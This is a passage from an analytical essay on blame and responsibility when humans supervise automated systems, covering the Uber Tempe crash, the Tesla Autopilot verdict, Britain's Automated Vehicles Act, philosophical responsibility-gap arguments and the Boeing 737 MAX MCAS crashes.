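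Uber suffered commercially. Arizona's governor suspended its self-driving tests, and it closed its Tempe operation. When it resumed testing, it kept to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 miles per hour. In December 2020 it agreed to sell its self-driving division to Aurora, another developer of the technology. But Carscoops' *Uber Paused Self-Driving After A Fatal Crash* (2026) reports that by June 2026 Uber was putting $500 million into Nuro, also a self-driving company.

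### Why it is hard to watch a reliable machine

Thirty-five years before the Tempe crash, the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained much of what would go wrong. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which dealt mainly with industrial plants and aircraft, she noted that designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, but leave people to do whatever the designers can't automate. The person has to watch for rare failures and take over when one happens. Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both, because they get bored when nothing happens and lose skills they no longer practise. The failures are also likely to be unusual ones that the designers didn't foresee. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because their operators so rarely have to act.

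The evidence on boredom goes back to the 1940s, when Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed signals. He had people watch a pointer move around a blank dial for two hours and report when it occasionally jumped twice as far as usual. They missed about 15 per cent of the jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter after that. Driving offers more to look at than Mackworth's dial, so his figures don't apply to it directly. But monitoring is still a problem, and Cañas (2022), in *AI and Ethics When Human Beings Collaborate With AI Agents*, cites interviews with 12 specialists in how people work with machines, nearly all of whom called poor human monitoring the main obstacle to automation fulfilling its promise.

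A second difficulty is that people stop checking a machine that rarely fails, which researchers call automation complacency. Vasquez had completed this 11-mile route 73 times with the car driving itself, and ATG's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. Her experience gave her little reason to expect a crash on any given evening.

A better machine can therefore make the machine and its supervisor more dangerous together. Suppose a car makes one dangerous error every 10,000 miles and its driver catches 95 per cent of them, so one error goes uncaught every 200,000 miles. Engineers then halve the error rate, but the driver, who now sees fewer errors, catches only 80 per cent. One error now goes uncaught every 100,000 miles, twice as often as before. These numbers are invented, and a large enough improvement in the machine would outweigh the driver's loss of attention. But a company that measures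 only how often its software fails can't tell whether the car and driver together are becoming safer or more dangerous.

Making drivers watch the road doesn't fully solve this problem. Wen, Kuroki and Asama (2019), in *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation*, cite a 2018 experiment by Victor and colleagues in which drivers watched the road and held the wheel when reminded. After about half an hour of nearly faultless automation on a test track, 21 of the 76 drivers still crashed into an obstacle they had seen, because they expected the car to deal with it. Wen and colleagues conclude that the key part of a driver's engagement is mental. They suggest that drivers who no longer feel in control may expect a car that needs constant supervision to alert them when they need to take over.

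### How long it takes to take over

Even a car that alerts its driver has to do so early enough for the driver to take over. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies and found that drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to respond to a request or a hazard. Averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to nearly 20 seconds. Drivers responded faster when the situation was urgent and more slowly when they were holding a device. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017), 26 drivers in a simulator took over when they felt ready. Half took longer than about 4.5 seconds, or about 6 seconds if they had been reading, and the slowest took more than 25 seconds.

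These times usually end when the driver first steers, brakes or presses a button. A driver who has grabbed the wheel may still not know what is in the next lane, so the figures probably underestimate how long it takes to regain proper control.

About 19 minutes before the crash, the car warned Vasquez that its system was disengaging, and she took control 3 seconds later. She was often looking at her phone that evening, but 3 seconds is an ordinary response time. The alert before the crash came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for any driver to react, so her only chance to save Herzberg was to notice the danger before the car warned her.

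### Was Vasquez a moral crumple zone?

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares some operators of automated systems to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argues that these operators take the blame for failures over which they had little control, and that this protects the technology and the organisation behind it. She developed the idea from accidents such as the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, where attention fell on the operators although the plant's design had misled them.

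Vasquez had more control than this description suggests. Her job was to watch the road, and she could take over at any moment by braking or steering. Her training lasted at least three weeks and covered pedestrians who cross away from crosswalks, whom she and other drivers said they met routinely. She put the phone in the console about 15 minutes before the drive started, so boredom during that evening's drive can't explain why it was there. Months of uneventful driving may explain why watching a show seemed safe, but that is a weak excuse when someone else's life depends on the driver's attention. She would have been at fault for watching it even if nobody had crossed the road.

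Cañas argues that when a person and an AI system work together, each one's responsibility for the result depends on how well it can supervise the other. This is reasonable if it means that people aren't to blame for failing at supervision that nobody could do, but not if it also excuses people who could have supervised and chose not to. The research on vigilance would be a much better excuse for Vasquez if her attention had lapsed for a second or two, instead of her spending a third of the trip looking down.

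Elish's idea fits ATG better. The company made the driver its main protection in an emergency, although it had caught 18 drivers using phones. During the same period, it removed the second person from the cars. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, said the company's decision to do without a dedicated observer was also automation complacency. Yet Vasquez was the only person prosecutors charged. They may have had legal reasons, since it is easier to prove that one driver was watching a phone than that a particular manager's decision was a crime. That helps explain the outcome, but it doesn't make the outcome a fair measure of who contributed to Herzberg's death.

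ATG relied on a system that would have failed even a much better driver than Vasquez. Suppose a more careful colleague in the same seat has watched the road all evening. As the car leaves the curve, she looks down for two seconds to record a stopped school bus on the tablet, as ATG asked drivers to do when it was safe. She looks up too late to stop, the car gives her the same useless alert, and Herzberg dies. If anyone blamed this driver for the death, she would be a moral crumple zone in the full sense. Vasquez was not, because she deserved a good deal of blame, but her fault was so easy to understand that it drew attention away from the system's flaws.

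### Whom people blame when control is shared

*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020) reports experiments testing whether people who read about such crashes also focus on the driver. In each story, the car killed a pedestrian. It had a main driver and a second driver who could override the first, and either could be a human or a machine. In some stories, the main driver was driving correctly and the second driver's override caused the crash. In others, the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the second driver failed to step in, so both made a mistake.

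When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a human or a machine. When a human and a machine both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less. The Tempe crash resembles the second situation, because the machine was driving and the human failed to correct it. The researchers warned that juries might therefore put too little pressure on manufacturers to fix their cars, and suggested that national safety rules might be needed instead.

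In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid*, Beckers, Siebert and colleagues (2022) studied a different situation, in which the automation failed and the driver had to take over at once. Participants judged how responsible the driver, the car and the manufacturer were. They recognised that the automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash, but still blamed the driver most.

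*In the loop, out of sync*, an anonymised abstract for a 2026 conference, reports two experiments about a case in which an AI system wrongly gave a hospital patient low priority and the patient died. Participants rated the responsibility of the system, the nurse who operated it, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital's board.

In the first experiment, 260 people judged a nurse who was in, on or out of the loop. They held the nurse about equally responsible in the first two cases, and their ratings changed a great deal only in the third. A driver who only watches the car is on the loop, so people may expect as much of her as of someone who approves every action, although she has no regular moment at which she must pay attention.

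The second experiment, with 520 people, also varied whether the system met Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking and tracing conditions. Participants held the IT staff and the board more responsible when it did not, but this had no significant effect on their ratings of the nurse. The effects were modest, accounting for about 2 per cent of the variation in ratings for the IT staff and 3 per cent for the board. Whether the same is true of drivers remains to be tested.

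### Why these judgements differ from a fair assignment of blame

The two driving studies suggest that people make different errors when they assign blame. In the Awad study, people blame the machine too little when its human partner has also made a mistake. Although a machine can't deserve blame, its designers can, and people who overlook the machine's mistake are likely to overlook the designers' mistakes too. In the Beckers study, people blame the driver too much, because they hold her responsible for something they know she was poorly placed to prevent.

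Correcting one error doesn't correct the other, because people can blame one party more without blaming another less. In Tempe, the Awad result is a reason to blame ATG more, but not to blame Vasquez less. The Beckers result gives little reason to blame her less, since the NTSB found that an attentive driver could probably have avoided the crash. It would be a strong reason to blame her careful colleague less.

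Participants in the Beckers study might reply that the driver agreed to supervise the car and is therefore responsible for the outcome. This argument is somewhat convincing for a paid and trained test driver. It is less convincing for someone who bought a car after seeing advertisements that made supervision look easy. It fails if people can't do the task, for example because it requires faster reactions than they have, although accepting the task can still make a person responsible for doing it carefully.

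A court may make a company pay even if the public mainly blames the driver. British law has begun to formally separate the company's role from the driver's.

### What supervision needs in order to work

A supervisor needs time to act. Companies can measure how much time people need and how much the machine leaves them. If drivers typically need 3 seconds to respond to an alert, an alert 0.2 seconds before impact comes too late, and the company should design the car as if nobody would respond. Driving slowly also helps. With full braking, the Volvo needs about 21 metres to stop from 44 miles per hour but only about 7 metres from 25, the limit ATG adopted after the crash.

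A supervisor needs information about the machine as well as the road. Vasquez's tablet showed the route and the car's movement, but nothing showed her that the software kept changing its classification of an object ahead, or that it had begun to delay braking. An attentive driver could have seen Herzberg but might have lost a second by assuming the car was about to slow down. A simple signal that the software was uncertain would have given the driver a reason not to wait, as long as it didn't sound so often that drivers learned to ignore it.

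Skill includes knowing how the machine fails and having recent practice at taking over, but not staying alert for hours, which training can't make people good at. ATG later treated keeping drivers attentive as the company's job. It put a second person back in the car, limited drivers to four hours per shift with a break after two, and installed a camera that sounded a chime and notified a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds. The test-track experiment with the obstacle suggests that such a camera isn't enough by itself, because it can detect where a driver is looking but not whether she is ready to act.

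Vasquez had full authority to take control of the car. But supervisors also need authority over their working conditions, including the power to refuse to work a shift alone or to stop a test they consider unsafe. A driver who can brake but can't get a second person back into the car has no authority over the decisions that made the last few seconds dangerous. After the crash, ATG allowed any employee to request a halt to testing over a safety concern. This right is useful only if managers sometimes grant the request and don't punish the employee for the lost time.

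## The Tesla Autopilot verdict and British law on who answers for delegated driving

Prosecutors charged only the driver over the death in Tempe. In August 2025, a Miami jury divided responsibility for another bystander's death between an inattentive driver and Tesla. The driver's Tesla was using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that steers and controls speed but requires the driver to watch the road at all times. According to Axios' *Tesla ordered to pay millions over deadly Autopilot crash* (2025), this was the first verdict to hold Tesla partly liable for misuse of the system.

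### The crash in Key Largo

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S about 100 miles home from work. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, which draws on the judge's pre-trial opinion, describes the crash. McGee dropped his phone during a call to an airline and bent down to find it. His car went through a stop sign at a T-junction at about 62 miles per hour, in a 45 zone, and hit a parked Chevrolet. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and Dillon Angulo were standing next to the Chevrolet. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

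Autopilot was on, but McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode its control of the speed. He was supposed to be supervising the system but wasn't. Tesla instructed drivers to use Autopilot only on divided highways without stop signs or crossing traffic, but the car let him turn it on anyway.

The car sensed the force of drivers' hands on the steering wheel to check that they were paying attention. Some owners got around this check by wedging an orange or a water bottle into the wheel. If a driver ignored the warnings, Autopilot switched off in what Tesla called a "strikeout", but the driver could get it back by shifting into park and back into drive. McGee had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car, including one on the journey that ended in the crash.

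### How the jury divided the fault

The jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. It put the harm to Benavides Leon's parents at $59 million and the harm to Angulo at $70 million, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett. Tesla's share of that $129 million is about $43 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim, so Tesla owes about $243 million. McGee wasn't a defendant, because he had already settled with the plaintiffs for an undisclosed sum.

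The eight jurors reached their verdict in less than a day and, as is usual, did not publish their reasoning. The Indiana Lawyer's *Tesla found partially liable for fatal 2019 crash* reports that they faulted the technology for enabling McGee to take his eyes off the road and for not warning him that the road was ending. The plaintiffs had argued that Tesla should have restricted Autopilot to suitable roads and done more to keep drivers attentive, and Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) infers that the jury accepted both arguments.

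The way Tesla had promoted the system probably contributed to the punitive damages. In a 2016 video, which turned out to be staged, Tesla told viewers that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". The jury also heard suggestions that Tesla had deleted data from the crash. Tesla objects that the judge had already rejected the claim that it withheld or destroyed evidence in bad faith.

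### What Tesla disputes

In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) blamed McGee alone. It argued that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash, and that its system met or exceeded industry standards. It also warned that any safety feature may embolden a few reckless drivers while protecting many others, so punishing carmakers for what those few do would discourage companies from adding such features.

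The first argument is a good answer to the complaint that the car should have braked by itself, since McGee was pressing the accelerator, but a weaker answer to the complaint about strikeouts. Making drivers wait longer to get Autopilot back would require no new sensor and would hardly affect careful drivers. One of the plaintiffs' experts said that a longer wait would have prevented the crash. Tesla called this speculation, and nobody can be certain that McGee would have left his phone on the floor if he had been steering, though he would have had more reason to look up.

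In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, saying the evidence "more than supports" it, according to The Daily Record's *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. Business groups told the court that the verdict could stifle innovation, Kang reported in *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say* (2026). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replied that liability gives companies a reason to make safer products, according to Curley's *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation* (2026). In November 2026, the appeal was still pending and Tesla was urging the court to vacate the verdict, Curley reported in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (2026).

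The court could also uphold the verdict but reduce the damages. Tesla argues that Florida law caps punitive damages at three times the compensation a defendant owes, which would cut the total to about $170 million. If the court accepted every reduction Tesla proposes short of cancelling the punitive damages, the total would be about $46 million. That is less than the $60 million settlement Tesla rejected before the trial, according to Electrek (2026).

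### The British answer

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a car as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone watching it in case they need to step in. The Act requires ministers to set safety principles under which such cars will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

When an authorised car is driving itself, the person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge". Prosecutors can't charge that person with offences that arise from how the car drives, such as speeding or dangerous driving. The user keeps other duties, such as having insurance and making sure children wear seat belts. If the car signals the user to take over, the protection ends when the time allowed for the handover runs out.

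The main duties fall on an "authorised self-driving entity", typically the manufacturer or the software developer, which must keep the car up to the safety standard. Regulators can fine it or withdraw the authorisation. The Act also makes it a crime to give regulators false safety information or to withhold information from them, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured. Compensation falls under a separate law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, under which the car's insurer pays the victim and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

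In June 2025, the Department for Transport said it would implement the full Act in the second half of 2027. It brought forward small pilots of taxi- and bus-like services without a safety driver to spring 2026. On that timetable, private motorists could not yet rely on the user-in-charge's protection in late 2026.

The Act wouldn't have protected McGee even if it had been in force where he was driving. Autopilot needed constant supervision, so it couldn't have qualified as self-driving, and a British court would have treated him as an ordinary driver. The Act's ban on marketing that is likely to mislead people into thinking an unauthorised car can drive itself is more relevant to his case, because the Florida jury had to judge a company that told its customers to watch the road while its advertising suggested they didn't have to.

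This is a clear improvement, but the handover is still difficult. A user who has lawfully been watching a film may have to take over and will then be answerable for the driving. Drivers differ widely in how long they need to take over, so whether the rule is fair depends heavily on how much time the car gives them.

### A crash for comparing the theories

A jury can divide damages, and a parliament can give drivers legal protection, without explaining why anyone deserves blame for what a machine did. Philosophers disagree about that, and a hypothetical crash helps to compare their answers.

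Suppose a driver lets her car steer itself along a country road, using a system she is supposed to supervise. The manufacturer has known for a year that the system sometimes fails to detect parked vehicles. The company relies on a camera that watches the driver's eyes and sounds a warning if she looks away. Four days ago, it released a retrained version of the camera's software to reduce false alarms. Nobody at the company realised that the new version mistakes looking at a phone in one's lap for looking at the speedometer. The driver dismissed the update notice without reading it. She is now reading a message on her phone, no warning sounds, and the car hits a parked van and breaks the leg of the man unloading it.

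### The argument that nobody is responsible

Andreas Matthias introduced the responsibility gap in *The responsibility gap* (2004). His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, and they can't control what they can't predict.
2. Some machines learn while they are in use, so they come to follow rules that no person fixed.
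3. People often can't supervise these machines either, because the machines are too fast, handle too many variables, or would cost too much to watch.
4. So for some of the things these machines do, nobody has enough control.
5. The machine can't be responsible, because it isn't a moral agent.
6. So nobody is responsible, although it seems that somebody should be.

Robert Sparrow reached the same conclusion about autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007), by eliminating the candidates one at a time. Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, summarises his premises:

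1. The programmers aren't responsible, because they can't fully predict or control what the weapon will do.
2. The commanding officer isn't responsible, because the officer's orders don't fully determine what it does.
3. The weapon isn't responsible, because it can't suffer from a punishment.
4. Nobody else is a plausible candidate, so nobody is responsible.

For a car, the driver takes the officer's place.

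The argument fits one part of the invented crash quite well, because no engineer decided that the camera should ignore a phone in the driver's lap or knew that it would. (The engineers retrained the software before release, so it didn't learn on the road as Matthias's machines do, but the result was just as unexpected.) The argument doesn't fit the other parts. The driver knew she wasn't watching the road. The company knew that the car could miss parked vehicles and that only an attentive driver protected against this, so it had good reason to test the retrained camera with people looking at their phones.

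The first premise is the weak one, because responsibility can be traced back to an earlier decision, such as the decision to use the machine. Nyholm gives the example of someone who chooses to use a dangerous device that behaves at random. They can't predict what it will do, but they are plainly responsible if it hurts someone. A responsibility gap arises only if nobody could reasonably have guarded against the surprise. If the company had tested the camera on thousands of drivers and it failed only with one rare kind of spectacles, the engineers might be blameless for that failure, though the driver would still be at fault for reading.

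### Nyholm: the car as a supervised partner

Nyholm thinks that the gap argument gives machines too much independence. He distinguishes grades of agency, each more demanding than the one before.

| Grade | What the agent can do | Does an automated car qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Pursue a goal in response to a picture of its surroundings | Yes |
| Principled | Also keep to rules while pursuing it | Yes, it follows traffic rules |
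| Supervised and deferential | Also act under an authority that can stop it or take over | Yes |
| Responsible | Understand criticism, and defend or change what it does in reply | No |

The car has these abilities only in traffic. Nyholm compares it to a small child, who has them in more situations but can't yet debate the reasons for what she does. If the child plays with her toys while her parents watch, she is acting on her own. If a parent tells her to rake the leaves and checks that she does it properly, Nyholm counts the raking as something they do together, even if she does most of it, because the parent sets the goal and supervises. He thinks the car is like the child raking leaves, because it doesn't choose where to go and people can stop or update it.

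Whoever is in charge of this kind of collaboration is responsible for it. Nyholm imagines an adult and a child robbing a bank. The child holds the gun and carries out most of the robbery, but the adult is responsible because he or she came up with the idea and directs the child. By the same reasoning, a driver who supervises her car is responsible for its driving. Tesla took this position in 2016 after an earlier fatal crash, saying that the customer is "always in control and responsible". But if the manufacturer monitors the car and keeps updating it, Nyholm considers the manufacturer's engineers the main people responsible.

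The invented crash combines both of these cases. Nyholm suggests asking who is supervising the car, who can stop it, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to observe it, and who understands how it works. The driver could stop the car and was best placed to see the van. The company understood the system better and had chosen how it drove and when it gave a warning. Nyholm admits he has no formula for such cases, but he insists that someone is responsible and that the open question is which people are most responsible.

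De Jong (2019), in *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*, replies that a gap can reappear here. The driver and the company each work with the car but not with each other. They have different goals, and nobody commands them both. Theories of shared responsibility usually deal with people on the same team, so they don't cover how to divide the blame between these two. De Jong is right about this, but the difficulty is in dividing the blame. If two strangers each leave a gate open and a bull gets out, there is still blame to assign, even if it is hard to tell who deserves more of it.

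### Köhler: the car as an instrument

In *Instrumental Robots*, Köhler (2020) accepts Nyholm's grades but denies that the driver and the car do anything together. Two people who go for a walk together share an intention, unlike two strangers who happen to walk side by side. Philosophers disagree about what sharing an intention requires. Margaret Gilbert thinks it involves obligations to one another, which would exclude any machine that isn't a moral agent. John Searle thinks it is a basic feature of biological minds, which would exclude machines altogether.

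Michael Bratman's theory gives Nyholm his best chance. In Bratman's view, two people share an intention to go for a walk if each intends that they go, each intends this to happen because of both their intentions and through plans that fit together, and all of this is common knowledge between them. Köhler argues that an automated car can do its job without meeting even the first condition. The car needs the goal of reaching the address, and the passenger needs to intend to use the car to get there. Neither needs an intention about what "we" will do. Adding a chain of command doesn't help, because acting together under someone's orders still requires a shared intention.

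Köhler concludes that the passenger uses the car as an instrument, much as police officers use dogs. A dog also has some agency and is not fully predictable, but we already have standards for the people who train and handle it. Trainers must prepare the dog for its job, check that it is ready, and tell users about the risks. Handlers must use it only for suitable work and protect bystanders. Köhler sees no moral difference between using a dog and using a machine if each has a 5 per cent chance of hurting someone. If everybody has met the standards and the risk was acceptably low, he calls any harm an accident for which nobody need be blamed.

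This account handles the invented crash well. The driver misused the instrument, and the company sold one with a dangerous weakness and then changed it without checking the result. Either failure is enough to make someone responsible, so there's no need to decide whether the car was a partner.

Updates are another point on which the comparison with dogs fails. Köhler says that designers have more control over AI than trainers have over dogs and should meet stricter standards. Updates let designers keep this control after the sale. A reasonable standard would require the company to test each update as thoroughly as the original car and to tell drivers about any change that affects what they have to watch for. A notice that most people dismiss unread does little to meet this standard.

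### Miller: tasks without duties

Miller also doubts that robots can act jointly with people, but he has a different theory of joint action. In his view, people act jointly when each does their part to reach an end that they have interdependently. If two soldiers fire at the same drone and either could destroy it alone, they have the same end but aren't acting jointly. Two people lifting a piano onto a truck are acting jointly, because neither can do it without the other. If a robot takes the place of one of them, Miller calls it a "joint doing" rather than joint action, because the robot performs a function that people programmed into it and has no end of its own.

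A robot can therefore fill what Miller calls an organisational role, such as moving furniture around a warehouse. It can't fill an institutional role, such as a police officer's or a teacher's, because such roles carry moral rights and duties that it can't recognise or act on. In the invented crash, the camera did a supervisor's job by checking whether the driver was watching the road, but the people who decided to rely on the camera, not the camera itself, had a duty to her and to the man with the van.

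Miller's theory is most useful for assigning blame inside the company. Large organisations work through layers of joint action, in which the members of each team act jointly and the teams' results combine into a larger joint action. One team may have known about the parked vehicles and another may have retrained the camera, while a manager approved the release. If the teams never spoke to each other, perhaps no engineer knew enough to see the danger. But if the manager's job was to bring their knowledge together, she may be the person most to blame. Köhler's category of "designer" is too broad to pick her out.

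### Wanting someone to punish

John Danaher describes a different gap in *Robots, law and the retribution gap* (2016). When something causes serious harm, people tend to look for a wrongdoer who deserves punishment. As robots cause more of the harm, Danaher expects people to keep looking but often find no one suitable. The robot can't deserve punishment, and the people behind it may have done too little wrong to deserve the punishment that the harm seems to call for.

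Compensation doesn't close this gap. Nyholm discusses a proposal by Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin that everyone who uses an automated car should pay towards the harm these cars cause, through compulsory insurance or a tax. They argue that all users take the same risk, and that those whose cars hit somebody are just unlucky. The money would pay for the injured man's treatment, but Nyholm points out that many people who want a wrongdoer punished would find it insufficient.

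Another option is to make a company's senior managers answer for everything its cars do, as some military rules do with commanders. De Jong takes up two of Danaher's doubts about this: that it could punish managers for crashes they couldn't have foreseen, and that it is hard to apply when many firms supply parts and software.

In the invented crash, people would have someone to punish, because the driver was reading her phone. But they might wrongly punish her for the whole harm, which would make her partly a moral crumple zone. If a gap in deserved punishment exists, people should accept it, however unsatisfying that is, because wanting to punish someone doesn't make anyone deserve it.

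### When a gap might be welcome

In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), Danaher argues that a responsibility gap may sometimes be good. Some choices are tragic, meaning that every option wrongs somebody or sacrifices something important. A doctor with one ventilator and two patients who need it may have no right answer and may feel guilty for years whatever she does. People can pretend that such a choice isn't tragic, accept responsibility for it, or pass it to someone else, and each response has drawbacks. Passing the choice to a machine might spare everybody the burden that another person would otherwise take on, and Danaher thinks that this is sometimes worth the loss of responsibility.

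The argument is humane, but it faces two difficulties. First, somebody has to decide how the machine will choose. If engineers program it to save the younger patient, they have made the tragic choice themselves, in advance and for many patients at once. The gap would be real only if nobody had settled how the machine would choose, and then it isn't obvious that a machine is better than tossing a coin. Second, a hospital that no longer feels the burden of choosing has less reason to buy another ventilator.

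The argument doesn't apply to the invented crash anyway, because the driver could have looked at the road and the company could have tested the camera without wronging anyone. It would apply if the car had detected the van too late to stop and could avoid the man only by swerving into a cyclist. Even then, the relief should cover only the choice between hitting the man and hitting the cyclist, not the failure to detect the van sooner.

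### What law can assign and what people deserve

A jury's percentages have to add up to 100 because they divide the damages. But one party can deserve more blame without the other deserving less. The driver in the invented crash would be just as blameworthy for reading her message if the company turned out to have been more careless than anyone thought. The 67 and 33 per cent in the Florida verdict are therefore a sensible way to share the damages, but they don't measure how much blame each party deserves.

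What a company pays also depends on who was hurt. Marquette University Law School notes that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the Tesla's own driver. If McGee had died and his family had sued, his 67 per cent share of the fault would have left them with nothing in most American states, even though Tesla's conduct would have been the same. Punitive damages are closer to a judgement of what someone deserves, but the company and its shareholders pay them, and few of those shareholders had any say in how Autopilot treated a driver with 23 strikeouts.

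Whether the law can close a responsibility gap by naming someone responsible depends on what responsibility is. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, distinguish two views. On the first, a person is responsible because of facts about them, such as their control over what happened, and other people can be right or wrong about this. On the second, which goes back to the philosopher Peter Strawson, responsibility rests on our practices of resenting and blaming one another. Oimann and Tollon found no authors who believe in the gap and hold the second view. That makes sense, since practices can change to cover new kinds of harm.

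But even on the second view, a practice can be mistaken, because defenders of that view accept that blame has to be fitting. Toddlers wouldn't become responsible for breaking things if most people began to blame them, and a law that makes an insurer pay for a crash can't make the insurer deserve blame.

The law can also protect someone who deserves blame. Suppose a user-in-charge looks up from a film and sees that the car is heading for a child. The car hasn't told him to take over. He has time to brake but goes back to the film, and the car hits the child. He would deserve severe blame, but the British Act would probably protect him from a charge of dangerous driving because he wasn't driving. There is a good reason for such a rule, since a law that punished users for what they noticed would push them back into supervising the car, which people do badly.

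## Flight systems that can override the pilot

A driver who has let a car steer can usually take back control by braking or turning the wheel. Some aircraft systems, however, take control from a pilot who has not handed it over. MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX repeatedly pushed the noses of two airliners down while their pilots tried to hold them up. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 fighter pulls the aircraft up when its pilot is about to fly into the ground, and has saved about a dozen pilots.

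Neither system learns. Engineers wrote the rules of both by hand, and the same inputs always produce the same response. This makes it possible to ask when a machine should have authority over a person without also asking what a learned policy might do.

### How one sensor kept pushing the nose down

Boeing added MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) so that the 737 MAX would feel the same to pilots as the previous generation of 737s, according to Fortune (2020). The MAX tended to pitch up, and MCAS countered this by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. It was active only while a pilot was flying by hand.

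MCAS relied on a vane near the front of the plane that measures the angle of attack, the angle at which the plane meets the oncoming air. If this angle gets too high, the wings lose lift and the plane stalls. The MAX had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. When the reading was too high, MCAS moved the stabiliser for up to ten seconds. Pilots could interrupt this with a switch on the control column, but MCAS could start again five seconds after they released the switch if the reading was still too high.

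With a working sensor, MCAS stops by itself because lowering the nose lowers the reading. But if a sensor reads 21 degrees too high, the reading can stay above the limit even after the nose has dropped, so MCAS keeps activating.

This happened on Lion Air flight 610 on 29 October 2018. The Indonesian investigators, KNKT, found a 21-degree difference between the two sensors, most likely because a repair shop had miscalibrated one. An engineer had fitted that sensor the day before without recording the results of the installation test. Fortune (2018) reported that the plane's trim system moved more than 30 times as the pilots countered MCAS. After 13 minutes the plane fell into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

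On 10 March 2019, a false reading set off MCAS four times on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. The engines stayed at takeoff thrust, and the crew found it increasingly difficult and eventually impossible to hold the nose up, according to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*. All 157 people on board died.

### What Boeing told the pilots, and what it assumed about them

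Before the first crash, neither the flight manual nor crew training mentioned MCAS, according to Indonesian findings reported by The Phnom Penh Post. Pilots did have a checklist for a "runaway" stabiliser, which told them to cut power to the motor that moves it. A week after the crash, Boeing issued a bulletin directing pilots to this checklist.

Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within three seconds, following guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. But in 2012 one of its test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to diagnose and respond to a false activation in a simulator, and had judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing noted this in six internal reports but told neither the FAA nor the airlines, and the rules did not require it to, CBS News reported. Boeing also did not test repeated mistaken activations of MCAS, according to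 AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. In 2016 one employee asked about repeated activations and another questioned the use of a single sensor.

A 2020 report by the majority staff of the US House Transportation Committee traced part of the failure to a different kind of delegation, in which the FAA lets manufacturers' employees do some of its certification work. The FAA had delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks for the MAX to Boeing in 2013 and 79 of 91 by November 2016, so most of the people checking Boeing's assumptions about pilots were Boeing employees.

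The pilots on the Lion Air plane's previous flight had the same problem, but they used the runaway-stabiliser checklist and landed. They didn't record this in the maintenance log, so the next crew didn't know about it. KNKT's list of contributing factors, which the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives reproduces, also includes the second crew's handling of the plane and poor communication, weaknesses that had shown up in their training.

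Investigators disagreed about how much the crew's performance contributed to the Ethiopian crash. Ethiopia's report gave the "repetitive and uncommanded" nose-down inputs as the probable cause (Werfelman, *Uncommanded Inputs*, 2023). The American and French investigators accepted Boeing's role but said that pilot error was also a critical factor (AviationPros, *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error*, 2023).

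Both sides can be right about the cause. Any mistakes the pilots made happened while they were fighting a system that Boeing had chosen not to tell them about. But a design that is safe only if pilots respond quickly and correctly has to allow for ordinary pilots on a bad day, with several alarms going off at once. The NTSB had similarly recommended in 2019 that Boeing reconsider its assumptions about how pilots respond to multiple alerts.

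The pilots formally had final authority over MCAS because they could switch off the stabiliser motor, but they first had to work out what was happening while MCAS was pushing the plane towards the ground. MCAS therefore overrode the pilots in a way its designers never intended. Its behaviour was simple enough to describe in a paragraph, which shows that a machine can be unpredictable to its user even if it doesn't learn.

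Boeing later changed MCAS to compare the readings from both sensors and stay off if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. It now acts only once each time the angle of attack gets too high, and it can't move the stabiliser further than pilots can counteract by pulling back on the column.

### A system that waits until the last moment

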